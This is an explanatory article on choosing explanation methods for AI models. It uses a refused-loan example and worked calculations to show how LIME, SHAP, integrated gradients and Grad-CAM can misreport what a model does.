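# Choosing an explanation method for an AI system: how the methods work, where they misreport the model, and which suits which domain

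## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation method for an AI system produces an account of why the system gave a particular output, or of how it behaves in general. Such methods are needed because most current systems learn from data. Training produces a model, a mathematical function with anywhere from a few dozen to many billions of adjustable numbers, and in the larger models nobody can read those numbers as reasons. Researchers call such a model a black box, and the field that tries to account for its outputs explainable AI, or XAI. An explanation can read well and still be wrong about the model, so anyone who acts on it needs to know what it gets right.

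### One refused loan, three explanations

A bank's model estimates how likely an applicant is to default, and the bank refuses anyone whose score is above a cut-off. The score is in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, so a higher score is worse. One applicant has a past delinquency (a missed payment), several recent inquiries from other lenders, a short credit history, and high utilisation, meaning that she has already borrowed most of the credit open to her. The delinquency adds 3 to her score relative to an approved applicant's, and the inquiries add 2.5. The short history and high utilisation add 4, but only when they occur together. These numbers come from *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). We also assume that her total is 3.5 above the cut-off.

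The bank could send her a feature attribution, which gives each input a score meant to show its contribution: delinquency 3, inquiries 2.5, short history 2, high utilisation 2. The scores add up to 9.5, the whole gap between her and the approved applicant, and the method has split the joint effect of 4 evenly. The bank could instead send her a counterfactual explanation, a changed application that would have passed. This one is identical to hers except for lower utilisation, which takes 4 off her total and puts her below the cut-off. Both are post-hoc explanations, which the bank computes after training for a model not designed to supply them.

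Another bank might use a printed scorecard instead of an opaque model. Staff add up points from its rows, which cover delinquency, inquiries and the combination of a short history with high utilisation, which is assigned 4 points. Because the scorecard is itself the model, reading it gives an intrinsic explanation, one that comes from parts that designers meant people to read and that also produce the output. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that an interpretable model has to stay within human-scale complexity. This is sensible, because a card with ten thousand rows would be just as exact but of no use to the applicant.

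The list and the changed application are local explanations, because each accounts for one refusal. The scorecard also gives a global explanation, since anyone who has it can work out how the bank would treat any applicant. Post-hoc methods can be global too, for instance when an analyst averages feature scores over thousands of applications.

MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. Learned models have no such rules. According to Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, explainable AI became a formal area of research in 2016 through a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. The briefing for prospective bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), listed questions that users bring to a system, including "Why did you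 do that?" and "When can I trust you?". Bidders could alter deep networks so that they learned explainable features, build models with a readable structure, or infer an explainable model from a black box. DARPA planned to judge the results mainly by users' satisfaction, trust, task performance and ability to predict what the system would do.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can do well on most of those measures without being true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. Earlier work on language processing had often conflated the two.

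A text generator is the plainest case of an explanation that can sound plausible without being faithful. Researchers train a second network on explanations that people wrote, then have it produce a paragraph for each of the first model's decisions. The paragraphs sound like good reasons because the network learned from human ones, but nothing ties them to the first model. A generator trained on loan officers' letters might write that the applicant changed jobs too often, even though the bank's model has no field for employment. How much harm this does depends on what the reader believes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A false explanation may do the most harm here when it is convincing, since the judge would have doubted a clumsy one.

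An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to the model. When the model's answer is right, the system highlights random content words; when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to trust answers with highlighted words and distrust those with highlighted punctuation, so their decisions improve even though every highlight is false. The system helps users spot wrong answers, but a developer couldn't use it to find out which words drive the model.

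It is less clear how strongly real readers respond to persuasion. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry along with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. They assigned 25 people to each condition. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones (calculated from the published figures). When the AI also argued for its answer, acceptance rose to 75% and about 58%. Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but not informative. That seems a bit too strong, because most of the rise was in right answers, and a five-point rise on roughly a hundred wrong answers could easily be chance. Participants who read arguments on both sides accepted about 47% of the wrong answers, which is at least a change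 in the right direction.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge faithfulness by inspection would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" need to be checked. They think it is a mistake to look for perfect faithfulness, because most explanations simplify the model and so won't match it on some inputs. The practical question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

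### Agreement and validity

Judging whether an explanation is faithful enough requires a measure, and researchers have been slow to agree on one. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences. In that classification, 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, while 11% formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve.

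In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define faithfulness by two conditions, agreement and validity. They work at Guide Labs, which trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to meet a version of this definition, so they have a stake in how strict it is. The conditions are still useful in practice.

Agreement means that a reader can use the explanation alone to predict how an intervention changes the model's score, within a tolerance $\xi$ fixed in advance. If the reader predicts a change of $\hat{\Delta}$ and the actual change is $\Delta$, agreement requires $|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$. In the loan case, an intervention resets one of the applicant's problems to the approved applicant's value.

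| Problem reset, the others left alone | Fall that the list predicts | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Past delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

With a tolerance of 1, the list passes on the top two rows and fails on the others. But it is right when history and utilisation are reset together, because 2 and 2 make 4. So the list is faithful for only some interventions, and the applicant can't tell which ones from the four numbers.

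This matters to the applicant because US lenders must state the principal reasons for a refusal, and a lender that reports the top two entries will name delinquency and inquiries. If the utilisation figure is a clerical error, nothing in that notice prompts her to check it, although correcting it would get her the loan. Shanklin and colleagues use the example to question lists that divide up joint effects. They don't conclude that lenders should score each problem by the effect of resetting it alone, because that rule fails in other cases. If a bank adds a penalty when either of two problems is present, and an applicant has both, resetting one leaves the penalty in place. Both problems then score zero, and the explanation omits the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues' broader point is that a list of scores can be read in more than one way. One reader may take it as a forecast of what single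 changes would do and another as a ranking, so someone has to specify the intended reading before anyone can test the list.

The changed application supports a much narrower prediction, that this one altered form would pass, and the bank can confirm it by running the model once. It doesn't show what clearing the delinquency would do. With the scorecard, the applicant's result matches the bank's exactly because both add up the same points.

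Validity concerns the altered inputs. Every score in the list depends on a baseline, the reference input that stands for a problem being absent. Here the baseline is one approved applicant, and "resetting" a problem has meant copying that person's value into her file. A different baseline gives a different list for the same model and refusal. If the baseline were someone the bank approved despite an identical delinquency, her delinquency would score zero. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline close to the cut-off, because that is the standard she failed to meet.

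Copying values across can also produce a person who could not exist. Suppose she is 22 and the approved applicant has a twenty-year credit history. Resetting her history alone creates a 22-year-old who has been borrowing since the age of two. This input is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who submits a picture of an apple to a classifier of bird species; a system with a suitable safeguard would report that it found no bird. A loan model without such a safeguard still returns a score. Madsen and colleagues accept an intervention as valid only if training covered the altered inputs or explicitly prepared the model for them. By that rule, the 4 beside "short credit history" is suspect. The model did return it, but it may reflect how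 the model extrapolates to impossible people and be a poor guide to how it treats real ones.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a dispute over whether an explanation method should force features to baseline values. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that doing so tests the model on inputs that never occur in real data and inflates the scores of correlated features. The alternative is to treat a feature as unknown and average over its likely values given the other features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum reply that this confuses association with causation.

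*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes a linear model trained on health-survey data to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, but the averaging method still gave it credit because it correlates with the features the model does use. That credit is reasonable as a description of the data, but as a description of the model it fails the agreement condition, since changing a person's body mass index doesn't change the output. Chen and colleagues prefer forced values for explaining a refused loan, where the bank's own model is what needs to be explained.

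An analyst explaining an ordinary model must therefore often choose between testing it on impossible inputs and crediting features that the model ignores. Guide Labs avoids this by hiding random parts of the input during training, so that the model is used to missing features. A bank could do the same by blanking out fields. Blanking a field would then be a valid intervention, but it would only show an applicant how the model treats her when her credit utilisation is unknown, not what would happen if it were lower.

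An explanation's labels can mislead even when its scores are accurate. Madsen and colleagues describe an internal variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The variable's score can perfectly predict the effect of changing it, even though the label omits gender. A lender who groups several fields under "credit history" runs the same risk.

### True of the model, true of the world

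People who call an explanation right may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The bank checks the model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with who later repaid. Phillips and colleagues, writing for the US standards institute NIST, distinguish this from the accuracy of the explanation, which can be accurate even when the prediction is wrong. If the utilisation figure is a clerical error, the refusal is a mistake, and a faithful explanation will show the model relying on the wrong figure. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against grading explanations by how well they match the reasons that people consider correct.

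The bank can check whether the explanation is true of the model without knowing who repaid, by comparing the explanation with the model's responses under the conditions above.

If an explanation cites high utilisation on a short credit history, it is true of the world only if that combination actually makes people default. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that an accurate model and a faithful explanation cannot establish this, even when both are perfect. Accuracy measures how well the model's outputs match outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures how the outcomes came about, so improving either one does not show whether the explanation is true of the world.

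Suppose that people who lose their jobs run up credit card debt and later default. Credit utilisation then predicts default very well, the model relies on it, and a faithful explanation shows that reliance. If the applicant opens a new card with a high limit, her utilisation drops and her next application passes, though she is no more likely to repay than before. The explanation correctly identified how she could get the loan, but it would mislead an economist who read it as a finding about why people default. The economist would need evidence from outside the model, such as what happens to borrowers when their limits change and their incomes do not.

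## Scoring inputs by changing them with LIME and SHAP

A list of scores like the refused applicant's often comes from a perturbation method, which changes the input, queries the model on each changed version, and calculates the scores from the outputs. These methods work on any model an analyst can query, because they don't need access to its internals. LIME and SHAP are two of the most widely used.

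### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input, and a small model that imitates it there can serve as the explanation. For a text classifier the steps are:

1. List the parts of the input that a person would recognise, here its words. Each can be present or absent.
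2. Make several thousand variants by deleting random selections of words.
3. Run the classifier on every variant $z$ and record its output $f(z)$.
4. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original $x$, using $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls off.
5. Pick a small number of words and fit a linear model $g$ on them, choosing its coefficients to minimise $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2$.

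The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. For images, the parts are patches of similar pixels, and the program greys them out instead of deleting them.

Tables need a different treatment because there is no obvious way to delete an income. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed the default software in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. It splits each numerical column into four bins, then builds a variant by picking a bin at random for every column and drawing a value inside it. The linear model's inputs record only whether each value landed in the same bin as the original, so the output reads like "income between 30,000 and 45,000 counts in favour". Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with enough samples, a feature scores zero if the model being explained ignores it, and the scores are proportional to that model's coefficients if it is linear. But the explanation depends only on which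 bins the applicant falls into, so two people whose incomes differ by one euro can get completely different explanations if a bin boundary runs between them.

LIME can be very useful when the question is simple. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's top words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer can see from such words that something is wrong, even if the scores are imprecise, and can confirm it by looking at the data.

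Ribeiro and colleagues also identified two cases where LIME fails. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", the presence or absence of individual patches can't explain why. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear fit will be faithful. They suggested measuring how well $g$ fits the variants and showing users the result, which seems like the minimum to ask for. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this fit for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) that predicts from census data whether someone earns over 50,000 dollars. Across 120 people, LIME's linear model accounted for a median of about 55% of the weighted variation in the forest's output. For a fifth of the explanations, it accounted for less than half.

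### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, or SHapley Additive exPlanations. It divides up the gap between the model's output for one person and its average output. The division follows a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Let the players join one at a time, credit each with the change when they join, and average over every possible joining order. With features as the players, the score of feature $i$ is

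$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $S$ contains those that joined before $i$. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly those features come first.

The value function $v(S)$ stands for the model's output when only the features in $S$ are available. Most models can't run with missing fields, so the program fills them in with values from a set of reference people, called the background, and averages the outputs. In the most common version, $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,Z_{\bar S})]$, where $x_S$ holds the applicant's values and $Z_{\bar S}$ holds the values from a reference person.

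Lundberg and Lee showed that only one set of additive scores has three properties: the scores sum to the output minus the average, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that its contribution grows or stays the same regardless of the other features. The scores are unique only after someone has chosen $v$, so this result doesn't prove that SHAP gives the one correct explanation, though people sometimes take it that way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a catalogue by Sundararajan and Najmi that lists at least four different "Shapley values" for explaining a model.

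Computing the formula exactly is expensive, since the number of subsets doubles with every feature. Ten features have 1,024 subsets and thirty have over a billion. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose program, Kernel SHAP, therefore samples subsets and fits a weighted linear model to them, much as LIME does. For $M$ features, it gives a subset $S$ the weight

$$\pi(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

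which is infinite for the empty set and the full set. The fit must therefore pass exactly through the average output and the applicant's actual output. LIME's fit has no such constraint.

### A worked example

Suppose a model approves an application (output 1) only if income is steady and no payment was missed, and otherwise refuses it (output 0). The four combinations of these two conditions being met or unmet are equally likely, so the average output is 1/4. One applicant meets both conditions.

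For SHAP, $v$ is 1/4 with nothing fixed. With only steady income fixed, $v$ is 1/2, because half of the reference people have missed no payment. Fixing only the payment record also gives 1/2, and fixing both gives 1. Fixing income first therefore adds 1/4 to $v$, and fixing it second adds 1/2, so income scores the average of the two, 3/8. The payment record also scores 3/8. The two scores sum to 3/4, which is the difference between $v$ with both fixed and $v$ with nothing fixed.

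If LIME uses the four combinations as its variants and weights them equally, the best linear fit is $-1/4$ plus $1/2$ for each condition met.

| Income steady | No missed payment | Model's output | LIME's linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 3/4 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 1/4 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1/4 |
| No | No | 0 | −1/4 |

So LIME scores each condition 1/2, and its small model predicts 3/4 for an applicant whom the real model scores at 1.

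If she lost her steady income, the model's output for her would fall by 1, not by the 1/2 or 3/8 that the two methods assign to it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for flexible models, inferring the effects of such changes from SHAP scores can be no better than guessing.

LIME's scores improve as the kernel narrows. If a variant with one condition changed counts a third as much as the original, and the variant with both changed counts a ninth, the scores rise to 3/4 each and the fit predicts 15/16 for the applicant. As the kernel narrows further, each score approaches 1, the true effect of losing either condition. But their sum then approaches 2, while the output can only fall by 1.

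In real tables, the kernel can shrink only so far before almost no variants carry any weight. Gaudel et al. (2022) point out in *s-LIME* that LIME sets the default width for tables to 0.75 without further explanation. When they set it to 0.1 for a wine classifier, every score was zero. A wider kernel makes the scores more repeatable, but the linear model then follows the real one less closely (*OptiLIME*, 2020). Garreau and von Luxburg also found that some widths give an important feature a score of zero. An analyst who keeps the default is still choosing what counts as "near this applicant", probably without knowing it.

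### The choice of baseline

SHAP has no kernel width, but its scores depend just as much on the background. Suppose the model and applicant stay the same, but 90% of the reference people have steady incomes and, independently, half have missed no payment. Steady income now scores 0.075 and the payment record scores 0.475, about six times as much, even though the model treats the two conditions identically.

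This is a sensible account of what sets her apart from other applicants, since nearly all of them have a steady income, but it doesn't show that the model gives more weight to missed payments. The same effect appears in a linear model with independent features, where a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Income scores zero for someone who earns the average, even if its coefficient is large.

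The choice of baseline can have a large effect outside credit too. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) computes Shapley scores for networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations. For one sample, a baseline of zero and a baseline equal to the sample's own mean gave very different maps. A field of zeros also removes mass that the physical system would conserve, so it changes what the network has to process as well as the point of comparison. *OperatorSHAP* recommends reporting the baseline with the scores. Another option, shown in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), is to draw replacement values from real states close to the one being explained. The scores then show how a forecast depends on small, realistic departures from the present. Shanklin and colleagues follow the same idea in favouring a baseline near the cut-off.

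A broad background can also bring in parts of the model that didn't affect the decision. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) study models that switch between formulas. Suppose a lender's model uses only savings for employees and only property for the self-employed, half of applicants are self-employed, and the three features are independent. SHAP gives an employee with above-average property a quarter of the credit for it that she would get if the model always used property, even though her score doesn't depend on property. It does this because it averages over versions of her that are self-employed. Amoukou and Brunel proved the general result for SHAP with exact computation and independent features, so more computing power doesn't fix the problem. They report that LIME has the same weakness. They are promoting a competing method, but the calculation in this example is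 easy to check by hand.

*VARSHAP* (2025) shows that a data point's SHAP scores can depend on data far from it. The experiment changed the relationship between features and outcome for one group of data points. For a point far from that group, the SHAP score of one of its two features went from positive to negative.

### Features that carry the same information

So far the features have been independent. Suppose instead that a model uses only feature 1, and feature 2 always equals it. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the applicant has 1 for both. Marginal (or interventional) averaging draws a missing feature from the whole background, which breaks the correlation. Conditional averaging preserves the correlation by drawing only values that fit the features already fixed.

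| | Correlation broken | Correlation respected |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ with nothing fixed | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $v$ with feature 1 fixed | 1 | 1 |
| $v$ with feature 2 fixed | 1/2 | 1 |
| $v$ with both fixed | 1 | 1 |
| Score of feature 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Score of feature 2 | 0 | 1/4 |

Accounting for the correlation gives half the credit to a feature the model never uses. The same effect gave credit to body mass index in Chen and colleagues' survey example.

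The reason to break the correlation is that the scores then describe the model. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) states that with marginal averaging, a feature that the model doesn't explicitly use always scores zero. A developer needs this guarantee to find out which fields drive the output. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing and colleagues recommend marginal averaging for almost all purposes.

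The case for respecting the correlation between features is that the explanation then depends only on inputs that could occur. Suppose two features are always equal, and one model returns feature 1, another returns feature 2, and a third returns their average. The models give identical outputs for every person who could exist, but marginal averaging scores them (1/2, 0), (0, 1/2) and (1/4, 1/4). The scores differ only because marginal averaging queries the models about people with a 1 and a 0, and training never gave the models a reason to handle those people in a particular way. Conditional averaging gives (1/4, 1/4) for all three models, and Aas and colleagues favour it for risk management.

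Conditional averaging also has a practical drawback, because it requires estimating how each feature depends on all the others, so the explanation relies on a second model of the data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that two current software packages for conditional scores don't provide confidence intervals with established guarantees.

A variant called asymmetric Shapley values partly solves this problem. It uses only the subsets that fit a known causal structure, as *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) explains. If feature 1 causes feature 2, then feature 1 must join first, and the conditional scores become 1/2 and 0 without any impossible people. If feature 2 causes feature 1, the scores become 0 and 1/2, so all the credit goes to the feature that the model ignores. The variant therefore helps readers trace an outcome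 to its causes, but it can badly mislead those who want to know which features the model uses.

Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with conditional averages and assumed independence between inputs only as a simplification. That shortcut has since become standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the fast version for models built from decision trees, use marginal averaging by default. SHAP values reported without further detail were therefore probably computed with marginal averaging, which breaks the correlation between inputs.

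Chen and colleagues' preference for breaking the correlation in loan explanations seems sound, provided that somebody checks how the model handles mismatched inputs. Breaking it may also make the scores easier to follow. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a version that draws each missing feature separately, which breaks all the correlations. Those ratings are evidence only of plausibility, and the same version produces impossible inputs more often than the others.

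### Variants that could not exist

LIME can also create unrealistic inputs, since it usually changes features independently. Patel gives the example of occupation, which many models store as a row of yes-or-no columns, one per job. If LIME changes those columns separately, it creates people with two occupations or none. Treating occupation as one feature prevents that, but LIME still draws the new job without regard to the person's age or education. The model scores all these people, and when LIME fits its explanation, it gives their scores as much weight as those of realistic people at the same distance from the input being explained.

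For images, one remedy is to fill a removed patch with something realistic instead of greying it out. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compares ordinary LIME with two variants that do this. It reports ten explanations for each of 100 images and measures how closely the rankings of the top ten patches agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary LIME scored 0.889 and the variants scored 0.852 and 0.723, so the more realistic inputs came with somewhat less repeatable explanations. Guide Labs' remedy, hiding parts of the input during training, isn't available for a model that has already been trained.

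### How much the scores move between runs

LIME and SHAP both draw random samples, so running either one twice on the same model and person can give two different lists of input scores. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Kernel SHAP five times per person on a fixed model, a neural network for tabular data called FT-Transformer. Each run used a new random background of 100 people.

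| Dataset | People explained | Pairs of runs with different top features | People whose top feature changed within five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On the last dataset, a borrower who asked twice for the main reason behind her score would have had a good chance of getting two different answers.

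The scores moved very little. Hwang and colleagues think that rankings flip because many features have nearly equal scores, so a tiny change is enough to reorder them. Rankings can flip even when the model is confident in its prediction. For one German Credit applicant, whom the model judged a bad risk with probability 0.94, the top three features were credit amount, existing credits and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in another. This applicant is an extreme case. Hwang and colleagues call a feature stable if it reaches the top three in at least four of the five runs, and this applicant has no stable features, while the median German Credit applicant has three.

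Patel's results look much more stable. Between two runs, the rank correlation of the feature scores was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, where 1 means an identical order, and the top three features typically stayed the same. LIME's score for age moved about five times as much as SHAP's, measured as a share of all the scores. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) likewise found SHAP almost deterministic on two datasets. The studies used different models and data, but much of the gap probably arises because Patel appears to have kept the same 40 background people throughout and varied only the sampling of subsets. Hwang and colleagues changed the background, so each of their runs compared the borrower with a different group of people.

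Consistent with this, a larger background made the results more stable. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 49% of pairs of runs with 100 background people and in 19% with 1,600. But a larger background takes more computing time, and even with 100 background people, each run took about 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor for the 9,000 people.

A popular shortcut is to summarise the background as 100 typical profiles by clustering. Repeated runs then agree closely, but on Give Me Some Credit, 78% to 90% of the resulting lists had a different top three from the list that Hwang and colleagues computed with the full training data. The bank would get nearly the same list every time, but its scores would be measured against a slightly different background. Fixing the random seed also makes the list repeatable, but it hides the variation without making the list any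 less arbitrary.

Preparing the data differently can also shift the scores. Patel replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of one of three equally wide age bands and left the forest unchanged. SHAP's score for age typically moved by about 0.02 on the probability scale, some 59 times as much as it varied between runs, although the predicted class changed for only 5.8% of people. The overall ranking hardly changed, so a shift like this matters little to a reader who only wants a shortlist of features, but it does affect comparisons between the sizes of age's and occupation's contributions.

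Hwang and colleagues recommend running the program several times and reporting the spread. An analyst can easily do this for a single applicant, and it would show her which entries on her list stay about the same from run to run. Repeated runs don't protect her from a provider with something to hide, because providers can build models whose attributions look harmless, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) note in reviewing earlier work in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

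## Gradients and heatmaps for images

LIME and SHAP need only a model's outputs, but they need many of them, and a photograph has far more inputs than a loan application. Anyone with access to a neural network's internals can get a score for every pixel from a single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights. Researchers usually present these scores, called feature attributions, as a heatmap laid over the image.

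### The gradient

Let $S(x)$ be the network's score for one class, say "fireboat", on an image $x$. The gradient, $\partial S/\partial x$, has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the score would change if that value alone changed by a tiny amount. For a linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, and it correctly predicts the effect of a change of any size. A deep network isn't linear, so its gradient reliably predicts only the effect of very small changes to the image.

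As Madsen and colleagues point out, people usually care about what would happen if a feature disappeared or changed substantially. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-input network to show that a gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change, can miss the effect of a large one. The network computes $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Starting from $x=0$, the output rises in step with $x$ until both reach 1, then saturates, meaning it stays at 1 as $x$ increases. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although resetting $x$ to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues found that in real image networks, saturation made gradients highlight irrelevant parts of a picture.

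### Integrated gradients

Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects gradients along a path from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

1. Choose a baseline for which the network's score is close to zero. For photographs this is usually a black image.
2. Make $m$ evenly spaced images between the baseline and the photograph. With a black baseline, these are copies of the photograph at increasing brightness.
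3. Compute the gradient at each one and take the average.
4. Multiply each pixel's average gradient by the difference between its value in the photograph and its value in the baseline.

As $m$ grows, the score of pixel $i$ approaches

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the saturated function with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) writes the method as a sum over $m$ steps, which gives 0.8 here for $m=5$ and 0.99 for $m=101$. In the limit, the scores add up to $S(x)-S(x')$, so a gap between the two means more steps are needed. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 gradient calls.

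However, the scores now depend on the baseline. With a baseline of 1.5, the saturated function is flat along the whole path and $x$ scores zero again. In photographs, a black baseline makes the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ zero for every black pixel, so these pixels score zero however much the network relies on them. A heatmap for a picture of a black cat could therefore leave out much of the cat. A white baseline would fix that but would give every white pixel a score of zero.

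When features interact, integrated gradients can also give a score of zero to a feature that affects the output. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$, $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight path, so it gets the full score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Yet resetting $x_2$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Shapley scores are 1/2 each, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. They proved that the straight path is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features with identical roles and values. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths keep the method's remaining guarantees, so the choice of path is another setting that affects the heatmap.

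### Grad-CAM

Many image networks are convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly it responds at each location. Filters in later layers respond to more complex patterns, and their maps are coarser. *Grad-CAM* (2016) explains a prediction in terms of these late maps:

1. Run the network and record the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer.
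2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of each map, then average over the map's $Z$ cells to get its weight, $\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\partial S/\partial A^k_{ij}$.
3. Add up the weighted maps and set negative totals to zero, which gives $\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\bigr)$.
4. Enlarge this grid to the size of the image and colour it.

An earlier method, CAM, worked only on networks with a particular final layer, so developers often had to modify and retrain their networks to use it. Grad-CAM works on ordinary convolutional networks without retraining.

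It is coarse, though. If the last layer reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a 7-by-7 grid, each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, and the smooth contours in the heatmap come from enlarging the grid. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) add in *A Comprehensive Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computer Vision* that the result depends on which layer the analyst picks. Steps 2 and 3 also lose information. The averaging in step 2 gives a weight of zero to a filter that raises the score in one part of the image and lowers it equally in another, so that filter adds nothing to the heatmap. Step 3 removes any region that counts against the class overall.

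### Scrambling the network's weights

Researchers often chose between heatmap methods by how good the pictures looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead tested whether the heatmaps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, an object-recognition network, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back towards the input, and compared the heatmaps at each stage with the originals. In a second experiment, they trained smaller networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared the heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. If a method's heatmaps stay the same in these experiments, a developer can't use them to find out what a network has learned.

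Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both experiments. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back, barely changed even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by the guided backpropagation one, also barely changed. Both methods produced results much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model.

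With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible through several stages of scrambling, but the signs of the scores changed so much that their rank correlation with the originals fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline survived because multiplying by $(x_i-x'_i)$ imprints the picture's shapes on the scores whatever the gradients are. Someone looking at a heatmap of absolute values could easily mistake a random network's explanation for a trained network's.

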